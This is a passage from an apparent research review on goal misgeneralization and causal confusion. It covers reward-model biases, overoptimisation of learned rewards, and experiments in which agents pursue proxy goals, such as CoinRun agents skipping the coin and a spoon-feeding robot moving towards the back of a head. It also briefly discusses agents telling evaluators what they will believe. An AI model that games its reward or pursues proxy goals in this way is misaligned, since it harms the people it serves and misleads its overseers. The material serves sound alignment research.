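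Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of journeys without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3% and the continuation score from 0.52 to 0.69. The continuation score is still well below 1, so the correction doesn't remove every failure.

The internal and behavioural tests agreed for the shortest-route model. Only 12.7% of intersections were readable at the 90% standard, although the original probe had been right in 91% of examples. The two figures may differ partly because an average over examples gives more weight to busy intersections.

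Internal tests can therefore distinguish faults that produce similar behavior. A model that loses track of its location may need practice on longer journeys, while one with an inaccurate map may need training on a different kind of route. Internal tests can also reveal a shortcut before it causes errors, as with the model that found shapes by their position and scored perfectly on short lists. But an accurate internal map doesn't make a model reliable. The random-walk model still made an illegal move on about a quarter of its journeys in the hardest detour test.

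## From predicting outcomes to pursuing them

The networks described so far predict outcomes, such as a diagnosis, a river's flow, or a taxi's next turn. Many of them relied on shortcuts, but we need a separate argument to conclude that a trained system's goals will rest on shortcuts too.

### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a care-home robot learns to bring medicine to a resident called Ruth, who always wears wristband 12 and sits in the same chair.

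Training rewards what the robot does, not its reasons for doing it. A delivery earns the same reward whether the robot was heading for Ruth, the wristband or the chair. Chang and Geng (2026) similarly prove in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that if a hidden cause produces both *X* and *Y*, a learner whose reward depends only on *X* and *Y* can't rule out that *X* causes *Y*, because either explanation predicts the same correlation. An experiment that sets *X* directly would distinguish the two explanations. Developers can also reward the steps of a system's reasoning, which helped in Chen and colleagues' test with changed rules of arithmetic. But writing those steps is also behaviour, and a system may write good reasons that don't determine what it does.

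Several goals usually fit the same behaviour, as all three do here. The argument then assumes that the network keeps whichever goal is easiest to learn. A wristband number is probably easier to read than a face, and image networks do favour features that are easy to read. Language models can also tie their behaviour to incidental features. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the statement that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the right answer. The paper also traces many such failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to accidental patterns in that data. These failures concern when a model applies a behaviour, though, not what it is trying to achieve.

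Finally, as long as Ruth wears her wristband in her chair, watching the robot won't reveal which goal it has. A predictor is exposed to unfamiliar conditions when someone gives it new data, but a system that acts can also create those conditions itself. Umbrellas are a good predictor of rain, but a machine couldn't make it rain by handing them out.

The assumption about ease of learning is the weakest of these premises. The others often hold almost by definition, but they show only that a wrong goal is possible. How often networks learn a wrong goal depends on what is easy for them to learn, and most of the evidence on that comes from networks trained to predict outcomes.

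### The goal-ambiguity lemma

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes part of this argument. Let *S* be the set of training conditions and σ any one condition. Let *U* be the goal that training rewards and *V* some other goal. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and *E*<sub>σ</sub>[*U* | π] is its average score on *U* under σ.

The training conditions are ambiguous between *U* and *V* if the same policies are best for both goals throughout training:

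argmax<sub>π</sub> *E*<sub>σ</sub>[*U* | π] = argmax<sub>π</sub> *E*<sub>σ</sub>[*V* | π] for every σ in *S*.

*V* diverges substantially from *U* if there is some condition τ in which every policy that is best for *V* does very badly on *U*:

*E*<sub>τ</sub>[*U* | π<sub>V</sub>] ≪ max<sub>π</sub> *E*<sub>τ</sub>[*U* | π].

In these terms, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it acts optimally for *U* in training but, in new conditions, acts optimally for *V* and very badly for *U*.

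The lemma assumes a training method that may produce any agent that acts optimally for *U* on *S*. If the training conditions are ambiguous between *U* and a substantially divergent *V*, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for *V* in all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, this agent also acts optimally for *U* on *S*, so the method may produce it, but it does very badly on *U* under τ. A robot that delivers to wristband 12 is such an agent, and τ could be a morning when two residents have swapped wristbands.

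The lemma shows only that misgeneralization may happen, not that it will or how probable it is, because it assumes only that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. If they had good reason to think that their method favours *U*, the lemma would not apply. Ambiguity is also a strict condition, since a single training morning with swapped wristbands would remove it for this particular *V*. But the developers would have to think of that case, and then of the chair.

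The lemma covers the agent described earlier, which may learn to predict an engineer's opinion of code instead of its correctness, even though every label in the training data is right. Another theorem covers evaluators who already make predictable mistakes in training. It shows that, under some technical conditions, every fully capable agent will give the evaluator's answer. But in that case the reward itself is higher for the wrong answer, so the problem is the objective and not how the agent generalized from it.

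### Reward functions learned from preferences

Reward models link prediction and pursuit directly, because they are predictors whose output another system then tries to maximise. Developers show people pairs of outputs, *A* and *B*, and train the model to give each a score *r* such that

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(*B*)</sup>).

If *A* scores 2 points more than *B*, the model predicts that people will choose *A* 88% of the time. Developers can test such predictions on held-out pairs, as they would with any classifier. If the scores depend on a shortcut, the system trained on them learns to pursue that shortcut.

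In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots. They computed preferences from a known true reward, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each task, and then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
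|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward was higher for the bad behaviour than for the good one (277 against 124 for feeding), so the problem was not simply that the robots had failed to find good behaviour.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. Let *d* be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth. The true reward falls as |*d*| grows, but the reward model had learned to use *d* instead. In front of the mouth, both give a higher reward at 5 centimetres than at 10. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, *d* is −10, so a reward of −*d* is higher there than at the mouth, where *d* is 0. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

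Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the robot's joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was a relevant one in the wrong form. Errors in the preferences made the results worse, although accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

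*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion. Tien and colleagues point out that it differs from goal misgeneralization because the robots never received the true reward. The robots pursued the reward they were given, but the reward model that produced it had generalized badly. The tasks were also small and simulated, and the shortcuts did not involve individuals.

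### What current reward models score

Reward models for language systems have similar faults. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models favoured answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench2 test. All five favoured confident wrong answers over hesitant wrong ones. An older model rewarded length. Developers of several newer models had tried to remove that bias, but their models penalised length and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

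Fein and colleagues also found something close to reliance on identity. They measured how strongly each answer resembled a language model's writing by calculating how much more probable the answer was under that model than under a panel of others. The reward correlated with this resemblance at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Style can therefore act as a proxy for which model wrote an answer. But some models write better answers than others, so part of the correlation may reflect quality.

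Held-out accuracy can hide such biases because the test data often contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting help predict the preferred answer in parts of RewardBench2. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance on the hard section of another test, RM-Bench, which controls for style. One model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) chose correctly in 87.6% of the easy cases but only 42.0% of the hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so surface features probably led it to the wrong answer in some hard cases.

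Even a small bias can have a large effect once a system maximises the score. In the standard method, the best policy makes an answer *y* probable in proportion to

*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) · e<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup>,

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability before training and β sets how closely the system must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose confident wording adds an undeserved 0.5 to the score. Between two otherwise equal answers, the reward model would then predict a 62% preference for the confident one, a modest error. But with β = 0.1, training makes the confident answer e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times as likely as the other.

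Removing one bias may just replace it with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but they also became overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has been removed or replaced, even if the tester knows the true reward. To find out, developers have to examine the newly trained system's answers and track several features at once. The researchers surveyed 30 published remedies, and none of the reports included enough evidence to tell whether the bias had been replaced.

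### If the system understands what people want

Anyone who watched the robot for a morning would infer that the medicine is for Ruth, not her wristband. A language model trained on a great deal of text about people might infer the same. The intended goal could then be the easiest to learn, so the tendency to learn easy solutions would help the developers.

Background knowledge can decide between goals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical training on cheese preferences, and the models came to express different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. This influence can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), such documents determined which of two motives a model followed about 90% of the time, but the preference reversed when 2% of the later training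 examples favoured the other motive. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning.

A system can also understand the intended goal without adopting it. An agent needs an excellent understanding of people to pursue the proxy goal of telling evaluators what they will believe. Better understanding therefore makes both the intended goal and this proxy easier to learn.

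### Goals that name an individual

The other objection is that some goals should depend on identity, as with the assistant that manages one person's bank account. Ruth's medicine is also meant for Ruth specifically. The error to look for here is a goal that has become attached to Ruth's label instead of to Ruth herself.

The definitions behind the lemma apply here. Let *U* be "bring the medicine to Ruth" and *V* be "bring the medicine to whoever wears wristband 12". The goals are ambiguous as long as Ruth always wears that wristband, so a test has to include situations where Ruth isn't wearing it and situations where someone else is.

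| Situation | Goal about Ruth | Goal about the wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth wears wristband 12 | Gives Ruth the medicine | Gives Ruth the medicine |
| Ruth wears wristband 7 | Gives Ruth the medicine | Passes Ruth by |
| Another resident wears wristband 12 | Withholds it from that resident | Gives that resident the medicine |

The robot must have some evidence, such as a face, a voice or a nurse's remark, that the label no longer matches the person. If the other resident were Ruth's identical twin, a robot with the right goal could make the same mistake because it lacked information. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a similar case, in which a football referee honestly repeats a linesman's error.

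We therefore learn more about the robot's goal from what it does when the evidence conflicts than from a single delivery. If its goal concerns Ruth, it has a reason to check when the face and the wristband disagree. It has no such reason if its goal concerns the wristband, and it could even shorten its trip by putting wristband 12 on the nearest resident.

A robot that passes the wristband test might still have a goal tied only to Ruth's face, so researchers would also have to vary her face, voice and room, one at a time. A goal about Ruth should stay the same after any of these changes, provided the robot can follow what happened, for instance by seeing a nurse replace the wristband. Researchers should also change what Ruth needs. If her doctor stops the prescription, the robot should stop the deliveries, even though her identity and labels haven't changed.

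Some goals should follow the label. A robot that reports to the head nurse should report to the new head nurse when someone else takes over the job. Developers have to decide whether they mean a person or a role before they can tell which result is a failure.

### Whether scale cures causal confusion

Some researchers expect larger networks and more data to remove most causal confusion. A shortcut fails somewhere in a sufficiently varied dataset, while the true causes keep working, so training a network to fit all the data favors learning those causes. Language models also train on what people have written about causes. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts optimally to every change in its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure.

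Sceptics reply that more data can't help when an important variable is missing. Suppose lay raters prefer the longer of two answers 90% of the time and experts 50% of the time. If a reward model gets half of its comparisons from each group and can't distinguish the groups, it will learn that raters prefer the longer answer 70% of the time. More comparisons from the same mixture make that estimate more precise, but it is still wrong for a service used only by experts. This argument is weaker if a large model can infer the rater's expertise from the wording of the question.

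Experiments support both sides. Fein and colleagues compared two reward models from the same training pipeline on questions that each could answer correctly. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the model with 0.6 billion parameters favored that answer 43.1% of the time, and the model with 8 billion parameters favored it 23.7% of the time. But another 8-billion-parameter model, trained differently, favored it 58.3% of the time, so training mattered at least as much as size. Murray and colleagues found that accidental patterns persisted in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

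The effect of size can also depend on the kind of error. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of fairly small language models. The largest were four times as resistant as the smallest to false claims in a prompt, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words from it.

Chang and Geng tested language models on causal questions and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo mistook correlation for causation in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the much newer GPT-5.2. Changing the prompts cut the rate for a third model, Llama 3.3, from 15.1% to 3.8%, almost as large a drop as the one between the two GPT models. After feedback on the outcome alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 91.4% of its errors and GPT-5.2 only 24.5%. But GPT-5.2 made just 50 errors, probably on the hardest cases, and it corrected 77.6% of them after a critique of its causal reasoning.

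Most of this evidence concerns how models represent the world. The theorem by Richens and Everitt takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't show which goal training produces. A robot could have a perfect model of how residents, wristbands and medicine are related and still deliver the medicine to wristband 12, and greater capability would only make it better at finding that wristband. Baines and colleagues come closer to testing how scale affects goals. In their experiments, a few conflicting examples could override the earlier motive in models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters.

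## Agents trained in small worlds

Making an agent more capable doesn't reveal which goal it has learned, so researchers study agents simple enough to train many times. In a small simulated world, they know the true reward and can build test levels where the intended goal and a proxy goal lead the agent to different places.

### A coin, some cheese and a partner

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for the first experimental demonstration of the problem. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and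 cleared obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so the raw success rate is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues checked for accidental hits by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as with a visible coin, so it had apparently been hitting the visible coin by chance.

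Varying the coin's position a little during training made agents much more likely to collect it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin much less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and less often still when more levels did. Shah and colleagues instead trained agents with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and those agents later collected it wherever it was.

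In a second game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, so this game needed more variety than the first. In both games the agents used a position in place of an object, much as the map models used coordinates in place of soil and vegetation.

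Two parts of the same agent can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent's critic, which estimates how much reward will follow, learned to value the wall at the end of the level, while its actor, which chooses moves, learned to move right. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases and kept moving right.

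To test whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all, the same team proposes comparing two explanations of its path τ. One is that it was heading for some goal *R*, which gives the path a probability of

*p*<sub>agent</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is the probability assigned to each goal in advance. The other is that the agent was a "device" that reacts to its immediate surroundings by fixed rules. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. The team tried this on scripted paths in a grid. It classified a path to the goal's old location as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, and a path that mostly wandered at random with a probability of 0.067. The sum over goals soon becomes impossible to compute in larger worlds, so most studies rely on simpler measures of competence.

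Shah and colleagues also described a failure that nobody had set out to produce. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the right order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that partner too. It kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included its past rewards, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

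This resembles a mechanism change because the new partner still filled the partner's role, but its route no longer showed the right order. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck. Getting stuck does little harm here, far less than competently following a bad guide.

An agent can also create the unfamiliar conditions itself. In another of these worlds, agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields to defend against monsters. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and was then tested for 200 steps. Later in the test, the shields had often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent kept collecting shields instead of focusing on apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced levels without monsters, and they switched to apples.

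### Colour, shape and luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to seek colour rather than shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. In many trials, the agent may therefore have chosen the only object it could see.

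The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, clearly visible objects and pure colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the main test, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Each agent then chose between two objects in 1,000 new levels. Agents hit the unwanted object by accident in about 20% of levels, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference for it.

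Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents were equally competent, taking about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random agent.

This happens partly because of how computers store images. Each image has red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in the first two. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. If the agent uses only the green channel, it can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem.

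To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Each agent's choices predicted how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.56.

The channel therefore accounts for just over half of the variation. It can't account for every choice, because a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, yet Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that agents using this channel preferred the line. Shape may have decided the choice in such cases. They also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one channel, and expected them to agree when given a yellow line and a red gem. These agents again split about evenly, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

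Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. At that rate, someone who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing such an agent.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young asked whether researchers can predict an agent's preferences from the tasks it trained on. Their agents moved through randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The 12 possible goals combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

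They trained one agent on each goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy further on a different red or black goal. The 12 original agents and 96 copies made 108 agents in total. For the tests, they added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran every agent for 100 episodes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

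Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent. They assumed that the difference between two objects' scores determines how often the agent chooses one over the other, by the same formula that reward models use. If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* 73% of the time and *A* over *C* 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The agent preferred the object with the higher score in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 300 agents, some of which had also trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

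Coherent choices are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem. An agent that always went to the object with the most red pixels would also choose coherently, but few people would say it wanted anything in particular.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but which mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

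Early goals continued to affect an agent's preferences after it was trained on new ones. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage mostly strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. An agent that already sought one red object came to value red more when trained on a red cross, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had nothing in common, order had no strong effect.

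To predict these patterns, Brown and Young developed a method they call **latent policy gradients**. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with just ten, written *w*, and simulates how training would change them. Each object has a list φ that marks its colour and shape. The agent's value for the object is

*v* = φ · *Sw*,

where the matrix *S* describes how readily the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects its value for another. With only the goal object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is

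Π = e<sup>*v*</sup> / (1 + e<sup>*v*</sup>).

The simulation then adjusts *w* step by step to increase

*J* = Π + τ*h*(Π), where *h*(Π) = −Π log Π − (1 − Π) log(1 − Π).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second, weighted by τ, is the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when success and failure are equally likely. This term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Training stops changing *w* when the slope of *J* is zero, which happens at *v* = 1/τ. The best-fitting τ was 0.698, so *v* settles at about 1.43, and the agent reaches the goal 81% of the time.

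A simplified example shows why early goals persist. Suppose training stops at a value of 1.4, all features are equally easy to learn, and none affects another. An agent starts from zero and trains on a red diamond, so red and diamond each reach 0.7. It then trains on a red cross. Red already contributes 0.7, and the simulation divides the remaining 0.7 equally between red and cross. Red ends at 1.05 and cross at 0.35, half of what cross would have reached without the first stage. Diamond stays at 0.7 because nothing in the second stage changes it. The agent now values a red diamond at 1.75 and the red cross it has just trained on at 1.4.

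The full method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents in the extended dataset. The researchers compared it with simpler predictors by measuring the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where a perfect prediction scores 0.

| Predictor | Mismatch, all agents | Mismatch on two-stage agents after fitting on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
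| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Leaving out the first stage made the predictions much worse. Across all agents, the predictions hardly changed when only the order was left out, so order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation. The method also predicted two-stage agents fairly well after being fitted only to one-stage agents, which is a harder test than predicting the same agents it was fitted to.

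Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. The seed mattered a lot in the earlier mazes, so some individual agents' preferences may be due to luck. The averages over many agents are more reliable.

### Why shape in one maze and colour in another

Brown and Young point out that convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, tend to classify by shape. But the agents that chose the yellow gem also used convolutional networks, so this bias can't explain the difference by itself.

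Object size probably explains part of it. In the original gem test, an object could shrink to between one and four coloured pixels, leaving almost no shape to recognise. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes measured 16 by 16 pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also made the shapes visible, but most of their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The choice of colours also matters. A yellow line matches a yellow gem in every colour channel, while a red line matches only one of the gem's two bright channels. The walls in Brown and Young's mazes were black, so colour did little to help agents find a black goal. Agents trained on black objects relied on shape instead, which lowers the average for colour.

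The fitted matrix *S* gives each feature a strength. Cross had 8.9, ring and plus 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Red and blue are therefore stronger than diamond, which matches the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond. A set of mazes with more diamonds and no black might have led to the opposite conclusion about whether agents prefer shape or colour. The two studies also used different networks and backgrounds, and nobody has varied these one at a time. We can conclude only that agents favour whatever is easiest to pick out in their particular images, as Hermann and colleagues found for classifiers.

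### Training against the worst case

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels. If levels that separate the true goal from a proxy are rare, failing all of them hardly lowers the average. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose training against **regret** instead. An agent's regret in a level is the best reward that anyone could expect there minus what the agent can expect:

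*G*(π, θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ),

where π is the agent's policy, θ the level and *V* the expected reward. A minimax-regret agent makes its largest regret as small as possible, whichever levels an adversary chooses.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training can only get within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. The team's first theorem generalises this. Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals, and let ε be the shortfall from the best possible average reward that training can leave. If α ≤ ε, some policy with a shortfall of at most ε pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly on the true goal. The goal-ambiguity lemma covers the case in which no training level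 separates the goals. This theorem shows that having a few levels that separate them may not be enough to prevent the failure.

The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This holds because the agent can observe which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level, and any policy within ε of that optimum has regret of at most ε on any mix. The corner-seeking mouse fails this standard because an adversary would keep choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner.

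This guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce the levels that matter and the reward is correct in them. For the care-home robot, developers would need a simulator that can swap two residents' wristbands and a reward that still depends on which resident is actually Ruth.

The team tested both approaches in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the dish was the proxy. The third repeated an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents collect keys to open chests and are rewarded only for the chests. Agents trained with many chests and few keys kept collecting useless keys when keys were plentiful.

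With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy unless about 10% of the training levels separated the goals, or about 1% in the world with the dish. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so no single percentage is safe for every task.

In regret-based training, an algorithm stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. In the corner world, every version of this method succeeded when 1% of the levels were separating levels. The strongest version, which also edited levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly, succeeded at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Weaker versions failed when separating levels were very rare, because they did not find any to repeat.

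Calculating the best possible reward exactly is unrealistic outside small worlds, so the practical versions estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level. In levels with many keys and few chests, an agent that gathers keys rarely earns a high reward even by chance. Its estimated regret therefore stays low, and the algorithm fails to select the levels the agent most needs for training. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the third world. The experiments thus support the theorem when the adversary finds high-regret levels, which current adversaries often fail to do.

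### A language model and a useless key

The agents described so far started training with random weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with much more background knowledge. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a grid written as text and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

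The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect its performance. These changes are like identity swaps because they change how the grid looks but not how difficult it is.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes to the goal, one route passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

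The model's attraction to keys resembles that of the agents in the chest game, but it must have a different origin because nobody had trained this model on these grids. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text that keys matter in games. The prompt also explained what the key symbol meant, which a model might reasonably take as a hint that the key was important. Mentioning another useless object in the same way would help separate these explanations.

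A wrong move can mean that the model has a different goal or that it represents the grid incorrectly. To tell which, the researchers trained probes to predict each square's contents from the model's activations. A small nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares, and it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A linear probe was much less accurate.

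The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, so many errors may have come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a different goal.

That figure probably overstates how often the model's wrong moves follow from its inaccurate map. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can fit an inaccurate map by chance. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls but only 37.4% in full mazes, where there is much less choice. The model's moves also matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

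The interventions gave weak support. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the map had been decoded with probes, did not change the model's moves. Replacing them in all layers at once changed its moves at certain positions in the text. The probes may therefore have found information that the model doesn't use in that form. The probes also had no category for keys, so they can't show whether the model represented the useless key as something to reach.

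### From small agents to larger systems

These experiments show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, even in a competent agent, because the researchers controlled the reward and observed the failure directly. They also allow causal conclusions that are hard to reach with large models. For example, Brown and Young could give otherwise similar agents different first goals and measure what remained of those goals after later training. Frontier models also go through several stages of training, so it is reasonable to check whether values learned early survive the later stages.

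It is less clear how often this happens in larger systems. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to fail, so these reveal little about how likely failure is in practice. A maze agent has no background knowledge about why anyone would want cheese, and a corner is easy to learn. A language model's background knowledge might favour the intended goal, but it might also introduce unintended associations, as the key example suggests.

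The remedies may not carry over either. Researchers can easily move a coin once they know that its position matters, but real training has too many unvarying conditions for developers to list. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life. It always booked restaurants, as she wanted, and it might keep booking them during the pandemic, when she would prefer a video call.

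The cost of retraining is another obstacle. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed hundreds of agents to find out that a preference depended on the random seed, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 500 times. The findings of a careful study of one frontier model may therefore be correct for that model but not for the next one, even if its developers repeat the same training procedure.

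## What language models take from examples of preferences

A language model's background knowledge could help it find the reason behind an example of someone's preferences. Suppose a patient always picks doctors who explain treatments carefully, and those doctors all happen to work in family medicine. Most people would guess that the patient cares about the explanations, but a model might infer that the patient prefers family doctors.

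Surface cues like the doctor's specialty could affect a model's guesses about what someone else values, its judgements of texts and people, or the values it acquired in its own training. Evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others, because a model can misread a user's values and still have good values itself, or read them correctly without sharing them.

### Guessing what a user values

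Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested such guesses by giving models examples of a user's choices between AI tools. In one scenario, the user needs a tool to review contracts. The examples always pair the same value with the same surface feature, and the test question separates them:

| | Tool that avoids harming people | Tool that corrects its past errors |
|---|---|---|
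| Examples | Adapts to its user (always chosen) | Always works the same way |
| Test question | Always works the same way | Adapts to its user |

A model that attributes the earlier choices to avoiding harm will predict that the user picks the harmless tool again, while one that attributes them to adaptability will predict the other tool. The researchers combined 11 values, such as justice and tradition, with 20 surface features. They asked each model 12,000 questions, each preceded by 5, 20 or 40 examples.

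The nine models chose by the value only 30% of the time on average, and every one scored below 50%. A model with no leaning would score 50%, because both explanations fit all the examples, so the models leaned clearly towards the surface feature. Giving them 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, which is unsurprising, since each extra example also fits both explanations. More recordings of the same patients fail to help a diagnostic network for the same reason.

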